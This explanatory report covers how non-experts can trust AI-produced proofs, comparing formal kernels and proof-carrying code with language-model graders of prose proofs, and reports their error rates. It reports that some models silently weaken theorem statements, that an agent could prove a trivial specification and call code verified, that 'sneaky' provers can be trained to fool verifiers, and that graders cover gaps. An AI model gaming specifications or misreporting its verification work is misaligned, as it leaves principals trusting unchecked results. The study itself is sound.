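# Can AI agents check proofs for people who cannot check them themselves?

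## Proofs, specifications and the program that checks them

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written out so completely that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians use formal proofs to settle whether a theorem is true, and engineers use them to show that a program or chip does what its designers require. Until recently, specialists wrote nearly all of them by hand, which kept them rare. AI models now write them in large numbers, and people who have never read a formal proof are starting to see claims that rest on one, such as that an AI has proved a famous conjecture or that an agent's code is formally verified.

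An agent's principal is the person it acts for. This report is mainly about principals who cannot read formal proofs and who ask an AI agent whether a theorem is proved or a program is safe. The agent might read the argument and give an opinion, or it might write or fetch a formal proof and run a checker, a program that tests each step of a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The principal needs to trust the agent much less when it runs a checker than when it gives an opinion, though how much less depends on exactly what the agent gave the checker.

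### Finding a proof and checking one

Take the statement that if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C. A formal proof of it can run to six lines:

1. A implies B (given)
2. B implies C (given)
3. A (assumed for the moment)
4. B (from lines 1 and 3)
5. C (from lines 2 and 4)
6. A implies C (because assuming line 3 led to line 5)

To test line 4, a checker looks up lines 1 and 3. It confirms that line 1 has the form "X implies Y", that line 3 matches X symbol for symbol, and that line 4 matches Y. The comparison doesn't depend on what A, B and C stand for, and it works just as well on line four million of a longer proof. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) prove this same theorem in the notation of a checker they built to be as small as possible.

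Nothing comparable exists for finding proofs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of basic logic, whether a proof of it exists. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) explains why proofs get so long by using Turing's result to show that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If every theorem had a proof shorter than some limit that one could calculate from the theorem's length, a computer could try every possible proof up to that limit and either find one or establish that there is none, which Turing showed to be impossible.

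In practice, producing a formal proof can take a lot of labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. The prover, meaning whatever finds the proof, may use guesswork, luck or methods that nobody understands without affecting the checker, which takes only the finished proof as input. Provers tend to grow large and ugly, as Appel and colleagues point out, because no prover of fixed size covers everything and people keep adding features, but a checker has no such reason to grow.

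### Front end, kernel and the de Bruijn criterion

Nobody writes research mathematics in steps as small as those six lines. People use a proof assistant, which is software that lets them write definitions, statements and proofs in something closer to ordinary notation. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean has a large front end and a small kernel. The front end parses what the user typed, expands abbreviations, fills in omitted details, and runs tactics, which are programs that produce parts of a proof automatically. It outputs a term in a much smaller core language. The kernel then checks that term against the rules of the logic, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes.

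With this division, mistakes in most of the software do no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces. *Trust*, a guide to what users of Lean rely on, notes that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to what the user has to trust. Like a tactic, an AI model that writes proofs is an untrusted source of terms for the kernel to check.

The exception is the theorem's statement, which the front end translates along with the proof. If someone has redefined a symbol, the statement on the screen can look like a well-known theorem while the kernel receives a different one and accepts a valid proof of it.

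The idea of a small kernel goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose system Automath dates from the late 1960s. Barendregt states the de Bruijn criterion as the requirement that a proof checker be small enough for a human to easily verify its code by hand. Otherwise the checker would need a second program to check it, which would need a third. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a version in which the system also stores the full proof, so that anyone who doubts the result can run the proof through their own checker.

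Paulson contrasts this with the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, when proofs were overflowing his machine's memory. LCF keeps theorems but discards their proofs, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem. This is just as strict while the system runs, but a sceptic has no proof to re-check afterwards. For a principal who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI, being able to re-check it is the main benefit of keeping it. Lean can export a finished proof as a plain data file, which separate checkers read without running any of the author's code.

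The checker described in Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* has 234 lines. Peano Lab, a teaching project for elementary arithmetic, also records how four defects in a sibling program, Lambda Lab, combined to make it report a finished proof of a formula, Peirce's law, that it had not proved. Lambda Lab had treated its tactic layer's report of success as final, with no independent check. An AI agent's message that it has proved something is the same kind of report and does not replace an independent check.

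### The trusted computing base

Everything that must be right for an acceptance to mean what it appears to mean makes up the trusted computing base. For a proof in a system like Lean it has these layers:

- the logic, whose rules must not allow a proof of something false, along with any axioms that the proof adds
- the kernel, which must implement those rules correctly
- the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel's source code into a working program
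- the operating system and the hardware
- the specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do; for a theorem, its formal statement plays this part

Someone who runs a verified program, rather than only relying on a theorem about it, also trusts the compiler that translated that program.

Some of these layers are easier to make reliable than others. Kernels have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false, but a second kernel written by different people is unlikely to have the same bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with several kernels. Extra kernels don't help when the specification is wrong, because they will all still accept the proof.

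The specification can also be the largest layer. Appel and colleagues tried to minimize the amount of code a user must trust to check that a stranger's machine code is safe to run on a Sparc processor. They needed under 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various Java virtual machines, the programs that did a similar job at the time. But 1,865 of those lines were specification, most of it describing what each processor instruction does, which is necessary to define "safe" precisely. They point out that a user must trust every definition the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, because a wrong one leads to a proof of the wrong theorem. Definitions that occur only inside the proof need no trust, however many there are, because the checker tests each one.

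### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a principal wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A routine that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [ ]. The proof is trivial and the kernel correctly accepts it, even though the routine is useless.

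The standard fix is to add a second condition. In Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a sorting algorithm's output must be in order and must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], this rules out [ ] and allows only [1, 2, 3]. The permutation condition is not enough by itself either, since a routine that returns [3, 1, 2] unchanged satisfies it. If the specification ignored how many times each element appears, [1, 1, 2, 3] would also pass. The whole specification takes a handful of lines in Lean, as the course text *Specifications in Practice* shows, and omitting half a line is enough to make it wrong.

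A specification gap is a difference of this kind, between what the formal statement means and what the person meant or was told. In mathematics, for example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would probably notice this error, because any attempt to prove the false statement would fail. The dangerous errors make the statement easier to prove than the real theorem, as leaving out the permutation condition did, because the proof then succeeds and doesn't reveal the error.

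Paulson thinks the danger is smaller in mathematics, where most of the definitions already exist, than in software and especially security, where somebody has to invent a formal description of a messy situation. That seems right for textbook mathematics, but less clearly so for frontier research, where libraries often lack the definitions and a person or an AI has to write them.

### Four jobs for an AI

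An AI can judge a proof, write one, run the checker or write the specification. The principal has to trust something different in each case.

When a model judges a proof without a kernel, the principal must trust that the model can follow the argument, would notice a gap, and accurately reports what it found. A non-expert cannot tell from the answer whether the model read the proof carefully.

Writing the proof is the job that requires the least trust in the AI, almost none, provided that someone else fixes the statement beforehand and someone else runs the checker. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who watched a model write 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler in four days, argues that the user then needs to trust only the specification and the checker. Someone else needs to fix the statement because, as the same essay warns, models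 sometimes silently weaken it to make it easier to prove.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as malicious ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the statement and a blank where the proof belongs, and the untrusted party returns a solution. The tool then confirms that the solution's statement matches the challenge's, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every configured kernel accepts it.

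If the AI runs the checker, the principal has to trust that it ran the real checker on the right file and reported the result unaltered. An agent can get this wrong in good faith. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and the editor still shows check marks beside a theorem when the placeholder is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. A separate command reveals it. Since checking is mechanical, the obvious safeguard is for somebody else to repeat it, which is usually easy but can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. He was able to compile it after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

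A checker helps least with writing the specification. The kernel has only the formal statement to work from, so the principal must trust that the statement means what they had in mind. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck for AI-written software, because only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Comparator has the same limit, since someone trustworthy has to write the challenge file. Jason Rute said in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025) that it is often unrealistic to assume the statement comes from an independent trusted party.

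A single agent may well write the specification, the code and the proof, and also run the checker. Asked for a sorting routine, it could write "the output is in order" as the specification, supply a routine that always returns the empty list, prove that the routine meets the specification, run the kernel and report that the code is formally verified. The proof would be valid, the kernel would check it correctly and the report would not be false, but the routine would not sort its input.

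An expert would catch this by reading one line. Neither experts nor non-experts will read 13 million lines of proof, and neither need to, but an expert can read the statement being proved. Buzzard considers this usually easy for a Lean expert, but he gives exceptions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. Another exception is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced that its AI had formally proved. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and in November 2026 Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. Even an expert ends up relying on indirect evidence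 about the statements of theorems like these, and someone who cannot read Lean has to rely on it for the sorting routine as well.

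## Language models that grade proofs written in prose

The simplest way to delegate a proof check is to give a language model the proof in ordinary prose and ask whether it is correct. This requires no kernel or formal statement, so people can use it on any proof they can type. The model may accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one, and the first error is usually worse for someone who cannot read the proof, because a rejection prompts a second look.

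### Error rates against expert marks

Researchers measure these mistakes by asking experts to mark model-written proofs and comparing a model's verdicts with theirs. Early results on competition problems were encouraging. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, marked them as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, while two humans marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. But accuracy can overstate how well a model grades, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct. A program that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

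Models were less accurate at grading university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the roughly 1,300 proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The models rejected correct proofs less often, and the highest rate was 12.3%, for DeepSeek-V3. Several models were too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts let a writer skip standard steps. Two of the seven also tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

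In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs marked by experts with PhD-level training. They deliberately kept plausible proofs that a grading model had graded inconsistently across runs, so their rates describe hard cases rather than typical ones.

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
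| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on both measures. But Claude Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.2 at writing proofs, accepted more wrong proofs than any other model tested. Models also reached some correct verdicts for bad reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of all the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of them with an explanation that matched the experts'. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current error rates are probably lower.

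*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common patterns in cases where models accepted wrong proofs. Sometimes the model repeats the flawed step in its own reasoning and approves it. At other times it fills a gap with its own argument and doesn't report the gap. One of the paper's remedies is a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

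The wording of the prompt strongly affects a grader's accuracy. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, by about 27 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. Someone who cannot check the proof has no good way to tell which prompt produced the right verdict.

Research papers are even harder to grade. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested graders on papers whose authors had later corrected an error. It reports that the graders missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even when all the errors they flagged over eight runs were pooled. They also flagged several other supposed errors per paper, some of which may be real.

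### Requests to prove something false

People often ask a model to prove a claim rather than judge it, and the request itself suggests that the claim is true. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested models on a set of false theorems. It asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each theorem, which was true, and the model tried to do so 97.7% of the time. The model also tried to prove the false theorems when asked, so its willingness to argue for a statement was no evidence that the statement was true.

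The best models have since improved a lot on this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test refreshed monthly from new mathematics papers. It asks a model to try to prove false claims. Since August 2026, these have been claims that a recent paper refuted, such as a disproved conjecture. A model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for proving something else without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or could not prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the claim is false. Grading is fairly easy, because any claimed proof must be wrong.

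None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 answers to the August questions claimed to prove the statement. In 77 the model identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it wrote that it could not give a proof. In the Open Proof Corpus a year earlier, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

Not every current model behaves this well. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October, which is possible only if at least 40% of its answers earned 0 or 1 point. The test measures whether a model is honest about its own attempts, which is different from being able to find a mistake in someone else's proof.

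### Models that grade their own proofs

An agent that grades its own proofs might favour them, but the evidence for this in mathematics is mixed. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no effect when models graded proofs from their own family. Dekoninck and colleagues compared model and human grades on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Humans gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0% of the available points, Claude gave them 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Because Gemini graded the proofs even more generously than Claude did, Claude's higher grade may not be due to favouritism. The comparison covers only six problems, so it is weak evidence either way.

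A model is likely to misgrade its own answers to problems it finds hard, so some apparent favouritism is just uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. With this correction, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on one set of mathematics problems, but it persisted in most of the models on a general multiple-choice test. Outside mathematics, *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific requests, found clear self-preference in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the strictest of three judges but markedly less strict with its own runs. Grok 4.5 showed almost no such effect.

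A model can also grade its own work badly without being biased towards it. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were least accurate when grading their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs. A likely reason is that the misunderstanding that led a model to make an error also makes the model miss the error when grading. Using a different model as the grader should help, but only to the extent that the two models misunderstand different things.

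### Training graders and provers against each other

To train a grader, developers typically show a model proofs that experts have marked and reward it for reaching the same verdicts. This can work well even for small models. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%.

A model rewarded only for its verdict can earn the reward by guessing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trained a second model to grade the grader's analysis and included that score in the grader's reward. The quality of the analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the grader's accuracy in predicting the proof's mark stayed the same.

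Kong and colleagues did see better verdicts from a similar reward. On 94 proofs held back from training, their starting model accepted 48.4% of the wrong ones. Rewarding correct verdicts reduced this to 32.7%, and rewarding sound reasons as well reduced it to 27.9%. Training on more hard cases marked by experts reduced it to 20.2%, but most of those cases were wrong proofs, and the model came to reject 43.2% of the right ones. After they added correct proofs, made by repairing faulty ones, the model accepted 23.0% of wrong proofs and rejected 18.6% of right ones.

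If a prover trains against a fixed grader, it may learn to write whatever that grader accepts, including wrong proofs. One way to address this is to train the two together. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

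They also gave the solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So the same method can make correct reasoning easier to check or errors harder to catch, depending on what the developer rewards. A principal normally doesn't know which of these rewards a model's training resembled.

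Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it worse at solving problems, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solver stayed as accurate in experiments, but the benefit to human readers had not yet been measured.

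### Asking three times

Running an unreliable grader several times might make it as reliable as a kernel, depending on how correlated its errors are. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong proofs, and a principal accepts a proof only if it passes three runs. If the errors are independent, a wrong proof gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they are fully correlated, so that the same wrong proofs fool the grader on every run, the probability is still 0.1.

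The principal needs to know how often an approved proof is wrong. If half of all submitted proofs are wrong and the grader passes every right one, about 0.1% of approved proofs are wrong when errors are independent across runs, and 9% when they are fully correlated. Real graders fall in between, but repetition removes only the random part of the error. If 8% of wrong proofs pass every time, more runs cannot reduce the share of wrong proofs that pass below 8%.

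In one test, the grading errors of different models were correlated. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran three cheap models from different developers on 1,000 olympiad proofs, of which human experts had failed 659. The published scores imply that the models passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of these wrong proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed about 0.5% of them, or 3 proofs. All three actually passed about 7%, or 45 proofs. The models were also given a correct reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

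Running the same model repeatedly helps even less. Kong and colleagues required their trained grader to accept a proof in eight separate runs. If the errors had been independent, this would have cut its false acceptance rate from 23% to less than 1 in 100,000, but the rate only fell to 15%. Larger panels also make shared errors outside mathematics. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the labels from nine models carried about as much information as those from 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

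*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions under which repeated checks can reduce the chance of accepting a false claim. A person runs a series of small checks on a model's claim, such as comparing the times of two sessions in a schedule. Each check passes a false claim with probability at most q. The person keeps a running value that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1/q after every pass, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ. If q is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, acceptance takes three passes. The bound must hold at every check, given the results of the earlier ones. If a grader that was fooled once is certain to be fooled again, q is 1 for the second check, and passing it leaves the running value unchanged.

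Even if every grading error is independent, an agent that can keep trying may eventually get a wrong proof accepted. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong proofs, an agent that submits 20 different ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). Agents often revise a proof until some check approves it.

Rerunning a kernel on the same proof doesn't help, because it gives the same answer each time. But a kernel doesn't misjudge proofs at random, so a prover that submits a million invalid proofs will get one accepted only if that proof triggers a fault in the trusted computing base.

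### Arguments with no formal version

The best defense of model graders is that a kernel usually isn't available. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, notes that most model-written mathematics comes with no formal proof or other mechanical check. A kernel also needs a formal statement of the claim to be proved, and arguments about a contract, a diagnosis or a policy rarely have one.

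Formalization is advancing quickly but still lags behind prose. Dekoninck and colleagues also give models new research results to prove in Lean. Human reviewers first removed results whose proofs seemed impractical to formalize, and in September 2026 the best model, Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of the rest. Without that selection, models scored near zero.

For everything else, people often have no realistic alternative to a model's opinion, and a grader that catches most errors is clearly better than no check at all. It is also useful for choosing between attempts. When Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini rank eight of its own proofs for each problem and pick one, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 47%. More than half of the proofs it picked were still wrong, so ranking first was not a good enough reason to believe a proof.

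A model's objections are more useful to a non-expert than its approval. The non-expert can take an objection such as "Line 12 assumes that the graph is finite" to an expert, who may settle it in minutes, whereas confirming an approval means reading the whole proof. Approval is also weaker evidence, even under strict rules. When Grayzel required all three models to pass a proof, human experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

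## Proof-carrying code: running a stranger's program safely

Someone who acts on a model's approval of a proof has to trust the model. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run a program from an unknown author without trusting the author or anyone's opinion of the program. The author attaches a formal proof that the program is safe, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

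Proof-carrying code was designed for operating systems that let an application install a small piece of its own code in the core of the system, where it runs fast but could corrupt everything else. One existing defence was to interpret the code and test each step, which is slow. Another was to accept only code with a digital signature, but a signature shows only who produced the code, not whether it is safe.

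### From policy to proof

The computer that will run the program is the host. The scheme works as follows:

1. The host's designer publishes a safety policy, which defines formally what a program may do. The policy includes a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it starts the program (for example, which memory addresses are readable), and the logical rules that a proof may use. It also includes a verification-condition generator, a procedure that goes through a program's instructions and produces a logical formula. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
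2. The author writes a program, runs the generator on it and finds a proof of the resulting formula by any available means.
3. The author sends the host the program and the proof.
4. The host runs the generator on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program as often as it likes with no further tests.

The host computes the formula itself in step 4, so the author cannot replace the theorem with an easier one, as AI models sometimes do when they write both a statement and its proof. This also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe.

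To justify the generator's rules, Necula and Lee described a model of the processor that tests every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. They proved that if a program's formula has a proof, the program never gets stuck on this model. Since every test would succeed, a real processor can skip the tests and get the same results.

The proof checker was about five pages of C code. Necula and Lee thought its algorithm was simple enough that programmers who distrusted their version could write their own.

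### A bounds-checked array read

An array stores values one after another in memory. A program that reads past the end of an array gets whatever is stored there, which may belong to another program. A well-written program therefore checks that a position is inside the array before reading from it.

Suppose the host gives a program the address *a* of an array's first value, the number of values *n*, and a position *i*, counted from 0. Each value takes up 8 bytes, so the value at position *i* is at address *a* + 8*i*. In a simplified version of Necula and Lee's notation, the program is:

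1. if *i* ≥ *n*, go to line 4
2. set *t* to *a* + 8*i*
3. set *r* to the contents of address *t*
4. return

The policy's precondition is that address *a* + 8*j* is readable for every *j* less than *n*. All the numbers are whole numbers from 0 upwards.

The generator starts at the last line and works back to the first. For each line, it writes down what must be true just before that line for the rest of the program to run safely:

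- Line 4 needs nothing, because the program only returns.
- Line 3 needs *t* to be readable.
- Line 2 sets *t* to *a* + 8*i*, so the generator substitutes that for *t*. Now *a* + 8*i* must be readable.
- Line 1 continues to line 2 only when *i* < *n*. The requirement becomes: if *i* < *n*, then *a* + 8*i* is readable.

The formula for the whole program states that the precondition implies this last requirement, for all values of *a*, *n* and *i*. Its proof is short:

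1. For every *j*, if *j* < *n*, then *a* + 8*j* is readable (the precondition, assumed)
2. If *i* < *n*, then *a* + 8*i* is readable (from line 1, with *i* in place of *j*)
3. The precondition implies line 2 (because assuming line 1 led to line 2)

If the author deletes the test in the program's first line, the formula requires *a* + 8*i* to be readable for every *i*. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so no proof exists. A common slip, writing *i* > *n* instead of *i* ≥ *n*, also makes the formula unprovable, because the program would then read position *n*, just past the end.

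Sometimes the author can safely leave the test out. Suppose the policy also guarantees that the array holds at least 8 values, and the program always reads position 1. Since 1 < 8 and 8 ≤ *n*, position 1 is always inside the array, and the proof can include this argument. Without the test, the program runs faster. The real rules also require addresses to be multiples of 8 and account for sums too large for the processor to store.

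If a program has a loop, its author has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, because the generator cannot work backwards through a loop that might repeat any number of times. For a loop that adds up the array, the invariant might be "*i* ≤ *n*". Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper that extends the scheme to programs with loops, that the formula then requires proof that the invariant is true when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it. The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because if it is wrong, the formula has no proof.

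### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, which are small routines that select which packets of data arriving from a network should go to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was guaranteed to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a human-readable form of machine code.

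| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets of the internet protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets of the TCP protocol sent to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, but it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic.

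The proof-carrying filters were faster than every alternative tested. The standard method, an interpreter called the BSD Packet Filter, was about 10 times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran only about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts tests into the machine code before each memory access. That comparison favored software fault isolation, because its filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory around the packet.

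Checking a proof took longer than preparing a filter by the other methods, but the host had to do it only once. For the TCP filter, faster running made up for the extra time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of roughly 1,000 packets per second, that is about one second and half a minute, respectively.

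The scheme worked on these four short programs, none of which had a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a routine that uses a loop to compute a checksum for packet headers. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand.

### A false rule in Special J

The next step was to certify ordinary software. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a system that used a compiler called Special J to translate Java programs into machine code for common PC processors, and that also produced a proof that the code was type-safe. A type-safe program uses each value only as the kind of thing it is. For example, it never treats an ordinary number as a memory address.

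The host had to trust much more code than in the packet-filter experiment. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted about 26,000 trusted lines in Necula's checker. The verification-condition generator accounted for 23,000 of these, and the rules about Java's types for another 700. An error in any of the trusted lines could lead the host to accept an unsafe program.

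One of Special J's type rules, for method calls, was wrong. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, reports that the error went undetected for more than three years. In Java, an object contains data and a link to a table of methods, the routines that work on that data. To call a method, the machine code finds it in the object's table and runs it on the object. League's *Typed compilation of objects* (2003) states that, for this to be safe, the code must run the method on the object whose table it came from or on another of exactly the same class. Special J's rule also allowed code to run one object's method on an object of a different class.

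League shows how an attacker could use this. One object stores the address of an array, and its method writes the number 42 into that array. A second object stores an integer in the same position. If the code runs the first object's method on the second object, the method treats the integer as an address and writes to memory there. By choosing the integer, the attacker chooses which part of memory to overwrite.

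The checker could work perfectly and still accept a proof that this attack was safe, because the proof would follow the published rules. The error was in the policy, which experts had written and everyone else had to trust.

An error in a generator could do the same damage by producing a formula that omits a necessary condition. Many modern program verifiers still depend on generators, including the one built into the programming language Dafny. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan note that people have found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, and they prove a generator correct for part of the language.

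### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel and colleagues removed both the generator and the type rules from what the host must trust. In their foundational proof-carrying code, the policy contains only basic logic and arithmetic, a description of what each processor instruction does, and a definition of safety. The theorem is about the machine code itself, which is a list of numbers. It states that wherever the host loads this list in memory, and whatever the processor's registers contain, the program will always have a legal next step. Executing an unknown instruction or reading a forbidden address is not a legal step.

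For the array program, the author would have to prove that one of the numbers stands for an instruction that reads memory, that this instruction reads address *a* + 8*i*, and that the program reaches it only when *i* < *n*. The generator previously did most of this work outside the proof, but now the work is part of the proof and the checker tests every step. The author can still use rules about types, but only after proving them from the basic definitions. Special J's false rule would have failed here because nobody could have proved it.

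This is how Appel and colleagues got the trusted code below 2,700 lines, about a tenth of Necula's total. They cite an estimate that early web browsers that could run Java had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Necula's 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine bugs and theirs about one, although the rate for a carefully written checker could be quite different. The part written in C compiles to about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a person to read and confirm that the compiler had not introduced an error or a deliberate back door. Appel and colleagues took such flaws seriously because an attacker can study a copy of the checker and design a proof to exploit any bug in it.

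The disadvantage was the size of the proofs. Wu and colleagues report that a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program, which they considered impractical. Necula's proofs were about four times as large as the program, and a later encoding reduced them to about an eighth of the program's size, not counting a file of type information that the host also needed.

Wu and colleagues solved much of this problem by splitting the proof in two. The author sends a set of type rules with proofs that they are correct, and the host checks these once. After that, each program needs only a short record that guides the checker through the rules. This added 366 lines to the trusted code. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, Necula and Schneck (2003) addressed the same weakness in Necula's own design by letting the untrusted author supply most of the verifier too,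 so that the host had to trust only a small part of it.

The theorem's statement depends on the description of the processor, so the host still has to trust that description. Leaving an instruction out of the description is harmless, because the policy then treats that instruction as illegal. Appel and colleagues suggest turning the description into a simulator and comparing its results with those of a real processor, a test that doesn't require reading a proof.

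### One policy for every program

The scheme suits a host whose owner cannot judge code, because the owner doesn't have to read the program, the proof or the policy. Necula writes that defining the policy is a job for the system's designer or a trusted person who knows its conventions well. The designer does this once, and the policy then applies to every program from every author. Since everyone relies on the same rules, it is worth an expert's time to look for errors in them, as League did. But an error in a shared rule also exposes every host that uses it.

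One memory-safety policy can cover every program because it doesn't depend on what the program is for. A packet filter, a game and a spreadsheet should all stay within their own memory. To be proved correct, by contrast, a sorting routine needs a specification about order and permutations, which would be meaningless for a packet filter.

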